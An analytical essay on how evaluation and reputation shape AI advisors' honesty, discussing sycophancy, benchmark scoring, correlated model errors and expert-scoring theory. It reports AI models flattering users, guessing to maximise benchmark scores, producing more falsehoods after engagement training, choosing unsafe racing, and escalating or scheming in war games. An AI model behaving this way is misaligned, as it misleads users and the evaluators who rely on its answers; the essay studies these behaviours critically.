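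The update looked good on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and went with the users' reactions. It has since said it will add one and will block a launch over such problems even when user trials look good. OpenAI had already promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to change its core training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy.

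This is one company's account of a release in which several things changed at once, so we can't tell from it how much the thumbs-up data contributed. It does show how an AI system's two kinds of reputation can differ. Ratings of individual answers favoured the sycophantic model, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was concerned about how its product behaved overall.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

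Agreeing with the user earns no points on a benchmark that has an answer key. Every answer is also checked, which in Cheng and Reshidi's model would leave only a little exaggeration. But most benchmarks encourage another kind of boldness, guessing when unsure, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains. A correct answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. A model that thinks its best guess has probability p of being right expects p points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. Abstaining can't protect a model's score on these tests the way recommending nothing could protect the reputation of Clara, the advisor on product launches.

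Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a passable answer containing a fabrication.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50 per cent calls for a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90 per cent calls for a penalty of 9. (For 75 per cent the article gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

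*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests AI systems that look up documents before answering, and deducts 4 points for each wrong answer. Since a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, answering is worthwhile only above 80 per cent confidence. At 90 per cent confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points. At 70 per cent, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the system should abstain.

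To see how this can change a ranking, suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each is 95 per cent sure of its answers to 60 questions and 30 per cent sure of the rest, and both judge their own confidence correctly. The cautious model answers only the first 60, while the guesser answers everything. On average they would score:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
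| 0 | 57 | 69 |
| 1 | 54 | 38 |
| 4 | 45 | −55 |

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in the instructions. A model with well-calibrated confidence could then do well at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, the best policy depends on a number the model isn't given. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* deliberately hides its penalty to measure how readily commercial systems abstain by default.

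The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks are the main reason models make things up. Kalai and colleagues describe another cause, which operates before any benchmark matters. If a fifth of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The evidence about right-or-wrong scoring is better when developers use it as a training reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that such rewards often make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy and increase its wrong answers in other subjects. Adding a reward for well-judged confidence made the model's confidence more reliable and its answers more accurate.

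Some benchmarks have since changed. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. When the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. In the current version, a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

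The new test scores knowledge and restraint separately. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57 per cent, but Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 per cent. Guessing can improve only the accuracy score, yet the company's overall ranking gives that score more weight. According to Raschka, version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10 per cent and avoiding hallucination 5 per cent.

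Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined reward boldness, and a few newer ones reward caution. Neither kind covers advice that is hard to check, such as how much work to delegate to AI.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write messages that an audience would prefer to a competitor's. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another AI model simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages at a time and gave reasons for their choice. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience had preferred. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

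After this version of the training, the models won slightly more than half of their contests against their untrained selves. El and Zou used a further AI model to detect falsehoods, meaning misrepresented products in the sales pitches and disinformation elsewhere:

| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with falsehoods before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
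| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off look more dramatic. It reports a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement alongside 188.6 per cent more disinformation, which is correct for Qwen on social media, but the disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. For sales and elections, the summary pairs the gain from one training run with the rise in falsehoods from another. For instance, it sets a 6.3 per cent gain in sales beside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the run that produced that gain raised deception by only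 5.7 per cent.

The size of the gain also poorly predicts the rise in falsehoods. Qwen barely improved at selling, yet its misrepresentations rose by 40 per cent. Llama became more engaging on social media while its disinformation fell by 29 per cent.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. This suggests that the simulated customers had fairly realistic tastes, at least in sales. But the experiment is only moderate evidence that competition for attention rewards bold falsehoods. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the rise in falsehoods could come from the training process itself. The audience may also have preferred a livelier style that tends to come with falsehoods. If so, better fact-checking during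 training might remove many of the falsehoods without making the messages much less popular.

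## Measuring how far AI advisors agree, and in which direction

A client who doubts one AI advisor can easily ask two more. If all three recommend the same thing, how much that should reassure the client depends on how often they are wrong together.

### How many advisors a panel is worth

Suppose N advisors estimate the same quantity, the error of each has variance v, and any two errors have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has a variance of v × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N. If the errors were independent, it would be v / N. The panel is therefore worth as many independent advisors as

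N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

If the errors of n advisors correlate at r, the effective number of independent advisors is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). Three AI models whose errors correlate at 0.77 are therefore equivalent to 3 / 2.54, or 1.18, independent advisors. At a correlation of 0.96, they are equivalent to 3 / 2.92, or 1.03. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.77.

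*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a simple statistical model of how shared training could produce such correlations. Each AI model has a hidden score on each question and gets the question wrong if the score falls below a threshold. The score is √r times a part common to all the models plus √(1 − r) times a part specific to that model. If r is 0.64, the common part has a weight of 0.8 and the specific part 0.6. Consulting more models averages out the specific parts but not the common part.

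### The correlations so far

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The answers had become known between 2019 and 2025. Each error was the model's probability of yes minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no.

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. A "buy" was right if the stock rose over roughly the next month, and a "sell" if it fell. All three models made a call on the same stock on the same day 189 times. All three calls were buys in 97 per cent of these cases when markets were calm, and in 96 per cent after the market fell.

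In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

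*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared the rough numerical estimates of 15 small models. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software.

| Study | Models | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro, forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Zhang, stock calls | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
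| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error*, numerical estimates | 15 | about 0.65 | 1.5 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |

Spiro gives the effective number of independent models as about 1.3, but that is the value approached as the number of models grows without limit. Three models would be equivalent to only 1.18 independent ones. The figure for numerical estimates uses a correlation that limits the influence of extreme errors, and the plain correlation was 0.83.

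### How much of the correlation is real

Some of these correlations would appear even if the models had nothing in common. Two forecasters who always say 50 per cent have perfectly correlated errors, because both are off by the same amount in the same direction on every question. Both errors depend on the outcome, and the less the forecasts track the outcome, the more it determines the errors.

This affects competent forecasters too. Suppose the answer to half of all questions is yes. Two forecasters who share no evidence each say either 75 or 25 per cent, and each leans the right way three-quarters of the time. Their errors still correlate at 0.75. In general, for well-calibrated forecasters with independent evidence, the correlation equals their average squared error divided by the variance of the outcomes. Spiro's models had average squared errors of 0.16 to 0.18. If the answer to half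 the questions was yes, the variance would be 0.25, and independent forecasters of that quality would have correlations of about 0.64 to 0.73, or higher if the outcomes were more lopsided. The measured 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the three models share anything beyond the questions.

The effective number of 1.18 correctly describes how little a client gains by averaging the forecasts, but averaging is a poor way to combine independent evidence. If the two forecasters in the example both say 75 per cent, their combined evidence justifies 90 per cent. If they had the same evidence, it would justify only 75. The client can't tell which case applies from the correlation of errors. A better check is to correlate the forecasts separately for questions whose answer turned out to be yes and those whose answer turned out to be no. In the example, both correlations would be zero.

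Spiro compares the 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But accuracy also affects this comparison, since more accurate forecasters have a lower correlation even if their evidence is equally independent. The models are also old. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report in *AIA Forecaster* that a system built on language models matches the best human forecasters on a standard benchmark. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems in Metaculus's comparison by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. Someone would have to measure the correlation again for models this good.

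The same problem is worse in the stock ledger. Suppose three models each say "buy" at random 98 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of stocks rise. All three would say "buy" together 94 per cent of the time, and their errors would correlate at 0.92. The ledger therefore shows mainly that the models all tend to say "buy". Zhang also reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for how often each model says "buy". Its value of 0.64 suggests that the models also agree somewhat on when to sell, but it depends on only a handful of "sell" recommendations.

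The unanimity figure also leaves out much of the disagreement, because Zhang doesn't count "hold" as a call. DeepSeek said "sell" in 27.5 per cent of all its calls, compared with 1.8 per cent for Claude. The enthusiasm isn't limited to AI, since only 3 of Zhang's own 833 calls on the same stocks were sells. The ledger covers one author's list of stocks over nine months, and people who keep such lists probably tend to choose stocks they like.

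Other methods give better evidence that shared error is real. Kohli shuffled each model's mistakes among questions of similar difficulty, judged by how much people disagreed about them. This would preserve any correlation that came from difficulty alone, but the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were also much more independent than the models, with effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 on three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. However, Kohli treated the answer that most of 100 people chose as correct, so a defensible reading that the models shared but most people rejected counted as a shared mistake.

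In the study of numerical estimates, the models' errors could be correlated simply because all models guess too low when the true figure is huge and too high when it is tiny. After removing that trend, the correlations were still 0.60 to 0.69. Models from the same family were no more alike than models from different families. The software study is less informative because it correlates the models' verdicts rather than their errors, so five models that were all correct would also have looked dependent.

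*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong, which excludes agreement that arises because both are right. The study covered more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

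Random picking is a low baseline for agreement, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong answer attracts three-quarters of the models that err and the other two split the rest equally, independent mistakes will coincide 59 per cent of the time. An error in the answer key would also make models that gave the same correct answer appear to share a mistake. But even when models err independently, a second opinion doesn't help a client if both advisors choose the same tempting wrong answer.

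Diversity is still useful where it exists. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that five models gave on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a smaller model trained specially for forecasting differed more from the rest. The researchers then tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among the models. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, although Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points. These results come from a small test without confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable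 than the sizes of the differences.

### Which way the models lean

Spiro's three models all overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average and by 25 points on technology questions. That comparison included only 24 technology questions, and before ChatGPT, human forecasters had overestimated yes on such questions by the same amount. Alur and colleagues describe a different bias, in which models hedge towards 50 per cent, for example by giving 60 per cent to an event that should get 85. The two biases may be related, because if the answer to most questions on a website is no, a forecaster who moves every probability towards 50 per cent will overestimate yes on average.

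Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour AI itself. Without mentioning AI, they asked 11 models for five ranked recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list on study and start-ups, 61 per cent of those on careers and 41 per cent of those on investment. Trabelsi and colleagues treat this as a measure of prominence, not bias, because nobody knows how often good advice would include AI.

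They then asked the models to estimate salaries for about 2,000 real jobs. The models overestimated pay by 11.0 per cent for AI jobs and 3.5 per cent for closely matched jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by 10 per cent, although the AI jobs in the matched pairs paid just 2.7 per cent more. All 11 models erred in the same direction. In a further test, they overestimated the number of credentials awarded, including degrees, by about 28 per cent more for AI programmes than for neighbouring computing programmes.

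The benchmark for the salary result was the "prevailing wage" in American visa filings, which reflects typical pay for an occupation in an area and may miss part of the premium that employers pay for AI skills. The credentials test doesn't have this problem, since it compares estimates with actual counts. Together the tests are fairly good evidence that models share an inflated view of AI's prospects, but they don't show that a model would advise a hospital or a ministry to hand over more decisions to AI.

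AI models' general investment advice depends more on the client than on any view of the market. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investment products. In most models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 per cent of what predicted the advice, far more than age, income or when the client would need the money. The models recommended shares to aggressive clients and bonds to conservative ones. When the models had to search the web first, three of the four gave different clients more similar portfolios, apparently because their searches all returned the same current products.

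AI models agree more closely than AI researchers about the danger of AI, and their median estimate of the risk is higher. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, their median was 5 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which narrows the spread a little, but far too little to explain the difference. Models released since March 2026 agreed more closely than older ones, and more expensive models gave higher estimates.

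There is no outcome to compare these answers with, so nobody can say whether the models share an error or have converged on a sensible figure. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgements, and notes that 18 per cent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A client who consulted several models could easily mistake their agreement for a consensus among experts, who disagree widely.

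### Delegation, racing and war

Few researchers have tested what AI models advise about handing decisions to AI, racing a rival or escalating a conflict. Most existing experiments test what models choose when they decide for themselves.

The closest test of delegation is by Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In 2024 they asked eight models how far they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending a film. All eight trusted the human more on average. The models then saw ten predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes. One predictor was right 90 per cent of the time and the other half the time. When the models had to bet 100 dollars on one of the two predictors, most favoured the algorithm, often even when it was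 the worse one.

Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average difference in trust almost disappeared, although the models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. The newer models were also much better at picking the stronger predictor. According to the regressions, one of the smaller models would typically have backed a stronger human 31 per cent of the time in 2024 and 93 per cent in 2026. For a stronger algorithm, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent. The remaining preference for algorithms was borderline statistically significant. Results like these go out of date quickly. Choosing the better of two forecasters is also a much narrower question than how much authority an organisation should give up.

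In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had models play a game about racing to develop AI. In each round, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development is faster and pays more immediately. The company that is ahead when the race ends wins a large prize, but the more often it chose unsafe development, the more likely it is to lose everything. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5 and 54 for GPT-5.4-nano. Three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. Human players chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time.

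These models did not share a tendency to race, but most played much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues found eleven patterns of play, all of which occurred among humans, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into just two. If advice worked the same way, a government's choice of supplier could determine how aggressive its advice was. But some of the play may reflect confusion. A small open model that Pham and colleagues tested recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the game only 22 per cent of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story also changed how often that model chose unsafe development.

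War games also give mixed results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models played the leaders of invented nations during a 14-day crisis. All five tended to escalate and build up arms, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), newer models differed more. Claude managed escalation with some skill, GPT was prone to wishful thinking and Gemini schemed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to nuclear proliferation and arms control. These experiments are poor evidence that models would all give aggressive advice, because a model that escalates when it plays a national leader might still advise a real one to wait.

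### Shared training or reputation

The models in most of these studies answered separately, so they couldn't copy one another. Much of their agreement must come from what they already had in common, such as text from the public internet and similar training methods. Spiro found some support for this. Across five subjects, the pattern of the models' errors closely matched that of human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT existed, though five subjects are too few to be sure.

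Collecting answers separately doesn't rule out reputational effects, however, because an advisor with nobody to copy can still lean towards what the evaluator already believes. If training rewards every model for pleasing people with similar beliefs, the models will lean the same way without seeing each other's answers. Kim and colleagues cite work in which models trained on human feedback gave less varied answers than other models. This is consistent with a reputational effect, but the training could also have reduced variety by removing bad answers.

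AI evaluators can reward shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues had some models judge others by using the judges' own answers as the answer key, a common shortcut when nobody has the right answers. When a judge gets a question wrong, another model earns credit only by making the same mistake. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company, and underrated more accurate ones. A developer who trained a model on these marks would teach it to agree with the judge. Correlated errors also strengthen the incentive that Scharfstein and Stein described, because a company whose model makes the same mistake as everyone else's can share the blame.

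A test for reputation would keep the model's evidence fixed and change who will judge its answer. Suppose a model's evidence points to no:

| What the researcher tells the model | If it only learns from others | If it protects its reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Other informed advisors said yes | Moves towards yes | Moves towards yes |
| The evaluator believes yes, but has no evidence | No change | Moves towards yes |
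| The evaluator will check the answer against the truth | No change | Moves back towards its own evidence |
| Nobody will judge the answer | No change | Moves back towards its own evidence |

Researchers have tested the first row most, although it can't separate the two explanations. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), models chose one word from each pair, first alone and then after being told that some number of other participants had all chosen the word the model usually rejected. On average, models conformed more as the number of participants rose to five, and changed little between five and ten. Someone who thought the participants' views were correlated would behave this way. If the correlation were 0.5, five participants would be equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and ten to 1.8.

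*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) showed models seven unanimous wrong answers before asking them to answer, and found that conformity depends on who the other participants are said to be. This difference could also be ordinary learning, if the model has reason to think some participants are better informed than others. Models don't always follow the majority. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to combine several forecasts, it gave too much weight to the outliers and did worse than a simple average.

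The closest evidence on the second row comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where even the standard chatbot favoured the user's leaning. That user was both the client and the evaluator. To separate the two roles, a researcher could tell the model that the client leans one way and that someone who leans the other way will grade the advice.

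## Evaluating advisors so that honest advice pays

Anyone who hires, trains or ranks advisors has to decide which of them may hear the others, what the evaluator sees, how to score the advice and what to pay for it. Each decision can make honesty more rewarding, though fixing one distortion often makes another worse.

### Who should speak first

The simplest remedy for herding is to collect every advisor's opinion before any of them has heard the others, which made the average forecast more accurate in the Estimize trials. But committees often have to debate openly, so someone must speak first. Under the Talmud's rules for capital cases, the lesser judges speak first. In *Information aggregation in debate*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) ask whether this order is best when all the members want to look well informed.

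Errors are independent in their model, so an advisor is again honest only while the shared belief isn't too strong in either direction. Suppose Anna's signals are right 77 per cent of the time, Emil's 68 per cent and Ben's 65 per cent. Ben is then honest while the shared belief is between 35 and 65 per cent, and better advisors are honest over a wider range. Suppose also that an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the client again earns 1 from a good investment and loses 2 from a bad one.

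| Order of speaking | Client's average gain |
|---|---|
| Anna first | 0.155 |
| Ben, Emil, Anna | 0.178 |
| Ben, Anna, Emil | 0.214 |
| All three separately | 0.214 |

If Anna goes first, the other two repeat what she says. If Ben and Emil go first and both favour investing, all three already put the chance of success at 80 per cent by Anna's turn. Even with a bad signal, she would think success slightly more likely than failure, so she agrees with them. If she speaks second, Emil suppresses his signal only when it couldn't have changed the decision.

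Ottaviani and Sørensen find that no speaking order gets all the relevant information from five or more experts of nearly equal standing. If the first two agree, the other three may withhold their own views, even though they could have outvoted the first two. Adding abler members can make the outcome worse, because more of the others withhold their views after an impressive early speaker. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, a study of two experts, finds that having the senior one speak first is generally better than having the junior one do so, and that letting the experts choose when to speak is better still, so having juniors speak first is not a safe default.

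Collecting opinions separately can also backfire when a question seems nearly settled. If everyone starts out 70 per cent sure that the investment is good, Ben will hide a bad signal even when he is asked alone. But if he first hears Anna advise against investing, the shared belief falls to 41 per cent, and he can be honest without hurting his reputation.

### What the evaluator should see

Seeing more of what an advisor does doesn't always help an evaluator. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that seeing the outcome of an expert's choice can help while seeing the choice itself does harm.

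In Prat's example, which we can picture as predicting a market boom, a boom is as likely as not. Good experts always recognise a coming boom, but when none is coming their signal is a coin toss. Poor experts' signals are always a coin toss. Half of the experts are good, and none of them knows which kind she is. If the evaluator sees both the expert's choice and what happened, and expects her to be honest, her reputation becomes:

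| Expert's choice | If the boom comes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on a boom | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Bet against one | 0 | 0.50 |

Betting on a boom is never worse for the advisor's reputation and may be better, so she does it regardless of her signal. She is then right half the time, and the evaluator learns nothing about her ability. If the evaluator sees only whether she succeeded, her reputation is 0.60 after a success and 0.40 after a failure. She then does best by following her signal, and she succeeds five times in eight.

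Investors can apply this by judging a fund on its returns without looking at its holdings. A client has to hear advice to use it, but could leave evaluating the advisor to someone who sees only the results. This arrangement is hard to keep to because, once the expert has chosen, the evaluator would learn more by looking at the choice, and an expert who expects the evaluator to look will conform. Hiding the choice is also worthwhile only if one option is much better evidence of ability than the other. If good experts also recognised the absence of a boom at least three-quarters of the time, they would be honest even while watched, and hiding their choices would only deprive the evaluator of information.

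The case for secrecy is stronger when outcomes are slow to appear, because experts are more likely to conform when they have less fear of a visible failure. Prat therefore concludes that evaluators shouldn't see decisions before they can see the consequences.

*Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows that seeing outcomes can also leave the client worse off when one kind of mistake does more harm than another. An engineer who thinks a dam has a 10 per cent chance of bursting should probably advise people to leave. But if her reputation depends on correctly predicting whether it bursts, she does better to say it will hold.

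The US Federal Reserve provides a real-world test of transparency. Members of its interest-rate committee believed that staff erased the recordings of their meetings. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had been transcribing and storing them, and the Fed soon agreed to publish transcripts after five years. Greenspan had warned that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) compared how 19 members spoke in the four years before and after the change.

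The table covers the part of each meeting in which members debated policy. The last column shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years' experience at the Fed. All figures are percentages of the average before the change.

| Measure | Average change | Extra change among newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
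| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +45% | +78% |

Members gave longer speeches and talked to one another less. These average changes could have other causes, such as the economic cycle or the Fed's light editing of later transcripts. Comparing newcomers with veterans is more convincing, because everyone attended the same meetings and newcomers had more reputation at stake. Newcomers also became less likely to voice dissent from Greenspan's proposals. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a made-up change in 1990, they found almost no such differences.

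Transparency also seems to have had a benefit. In the earlier part of the meeting, on the state of the economy, newcomers cited more numbers and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests that they had prepared more. The topics they raised also better predicted what their colleagues, including Greenspan, discussed later. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. But influence over the topics of a debate is an indirect measure of its quality, and they don't show that interest-rate decisions improved.

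### Scoring probabilities

A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities so that an advisor expects her best score when she states the probability she believes. The best known is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

For example, an advisor who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely can expect the following scores:

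- if she says 70 per cent, 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21;
- if she says 90 per cent, 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

She would also expect 0.25 if she said 50 per cent. In general, if she believes b and says r, her expected score is b(1 − b) + (r − b)², so herding and exaggeration both make it worse. Some reasonable-looking rules reward exaggeration instead. If the evaluator used the absolute difference rather than its square, she would expect 0.42 from the honest answer and only 0.30 from claiming to be certain of rain.

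A proper score gives an advisor reason to be honest only if she cares enough about the score. In the earlier example, the advisor heard that yes was 90 per cent likely, but her own signal pointed to no. Her honest estimate is 83 per cent, and to hide the signal she would say 94. Hiding it worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.013, but raises her expected reputation from 0.34 to 0.56 if evaluators take her at her word. For the score to outweigh that gain, the difference in pay between the best and worst possible scores would have to be more than 16 times what she would gain if evaluators went from certainty that she has low ability to certainty that she has high ability. Few clients can offer that to an advisor who hopes for years of further business.

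Ranking advisors by their scores also undermines the rule. Suppose that ten forecasters all think rain is 70 per cent likely, and the best score on that one question wins a prize. If all of them say 70 per cent, each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. A forecaster who says 71 instead wins outright if it rains, so her chance rises to 70 per cent, while her expected score hardly changes, from 0.21 to 0.2101. If others see the same opportunity, they will each try to report a higher number than the rest, and the forecasts will move towards 100 per cent. An evaluator who wants honest probabilities should therefore reward the scores themselves and avoid prizes for first place.

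Anonymity could remove the reputational reward, but it may not change the advice. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, mention reports that forecasters often give anonymous surveys the same figures they prepared for the public. They see this as a sign that the forecasts are truthful, since an anonymous forecaster has no reason to lie. It could equally mean that forecasters don't bother to prepare a second, more honest forecast.

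### Judging a single prediction

Deb, Pai and Said study an evaluator whose only decision is whether to hire a forecaster. The forecaster follows one event, such as an election, and receives a new private signal at each stage. If the evaluator could see these signals, she would look for consistency as well as accuracy, because accurate signals tend to agree with one another. But she sees only his reports, and a weak forecaster can fake consistency by repeating his first one.

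They prove that the best fixed rule is to choose one date, take the forecaster's prediction on that date, and hire him only if it turns out to be right. He then has no reason to say anything but what he thinks more likely. The date matters because a weak forecaster eventually catches up. Suppose a good forecaster's signals are each right 80 per cent of the time and a weak one's 60 per cent, and the outcome shows clearly who was right:

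| Signals received before the prediction | Good forecaster is right | Weak forecaster is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 points |
| 21 | 99.9% | 83% | 17 points |

With these numbers, the evaluator should ask for advice after five signals, even if the outcome is a long way off. She doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance. The result covers events with two possible outcomes. An evaluator who is willing to hire partly at random can sometimes do better.

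The drawback is that a single prediction is a poor test. A weak forecaster still passes 68 per cent of the time in this example, so a client who can wait should repeat the test on separate events. But Deb and colleagues rule out giving extra credit for a smooth series of forecasts about the same event. Such credit would encourage the stubbornness that Prendergast and Stole found in their veteran managers.

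### Paying after failure

None of these scoring methods helps with Clara, who advises against worthwhile launches because evaluators see her failures but not her missed opportunities. One remedy is to gather evidence on those missed opportunities, for instance by running small trials of a random sample of the projects she rejects. This can be expensive, and many projects can't be tried on a small scale. The other remedy is to pay her to accept the risk.

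*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* shows that the cheapest way to do this is to pay her after a failure. Suppose Clara would gain £100,000 if evaluators went from being certain that she has low ability to being certain that she has high ability. If she is 50 per cent confident that a launch would succeed, recommending it lowers her expected reputation by 0.02, which is worth £2,000. The company can offset this by promising her either £4,000 if the launch fails or £4,000 if it succeeds, since each promise has an expected value of £2,000.

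The company doesn't, because it also has to pay on the launches she was confident about. If she recommends every project that is at least 50 per cent likely to succeed, 31.25 per cent of all the projects she considers become successful launches and 18.75 per cent become failed ones. The average cost per project considered is £1,250 for the success bonus and £750 for the failure payment, or 0.0125 and 0.0075 per unit of career concern. The success bonus costs more because it goes mostly to projects she would have recommended anyway. This is true even if Clara doesn't dislike risk.

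Instead of paying cash, the company could guarantee her job for a period, or record whether a recommendation was reasonable when she made it. If its rules limit what it can offer after a failure, it should offer as much as they allow and make up the rest with a success bonus. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that a success bonus alone can also set how often an expert recommends taking a risk. They add that a client who wants fewer risks can reject more of the recommendations without changing what the expert advises.

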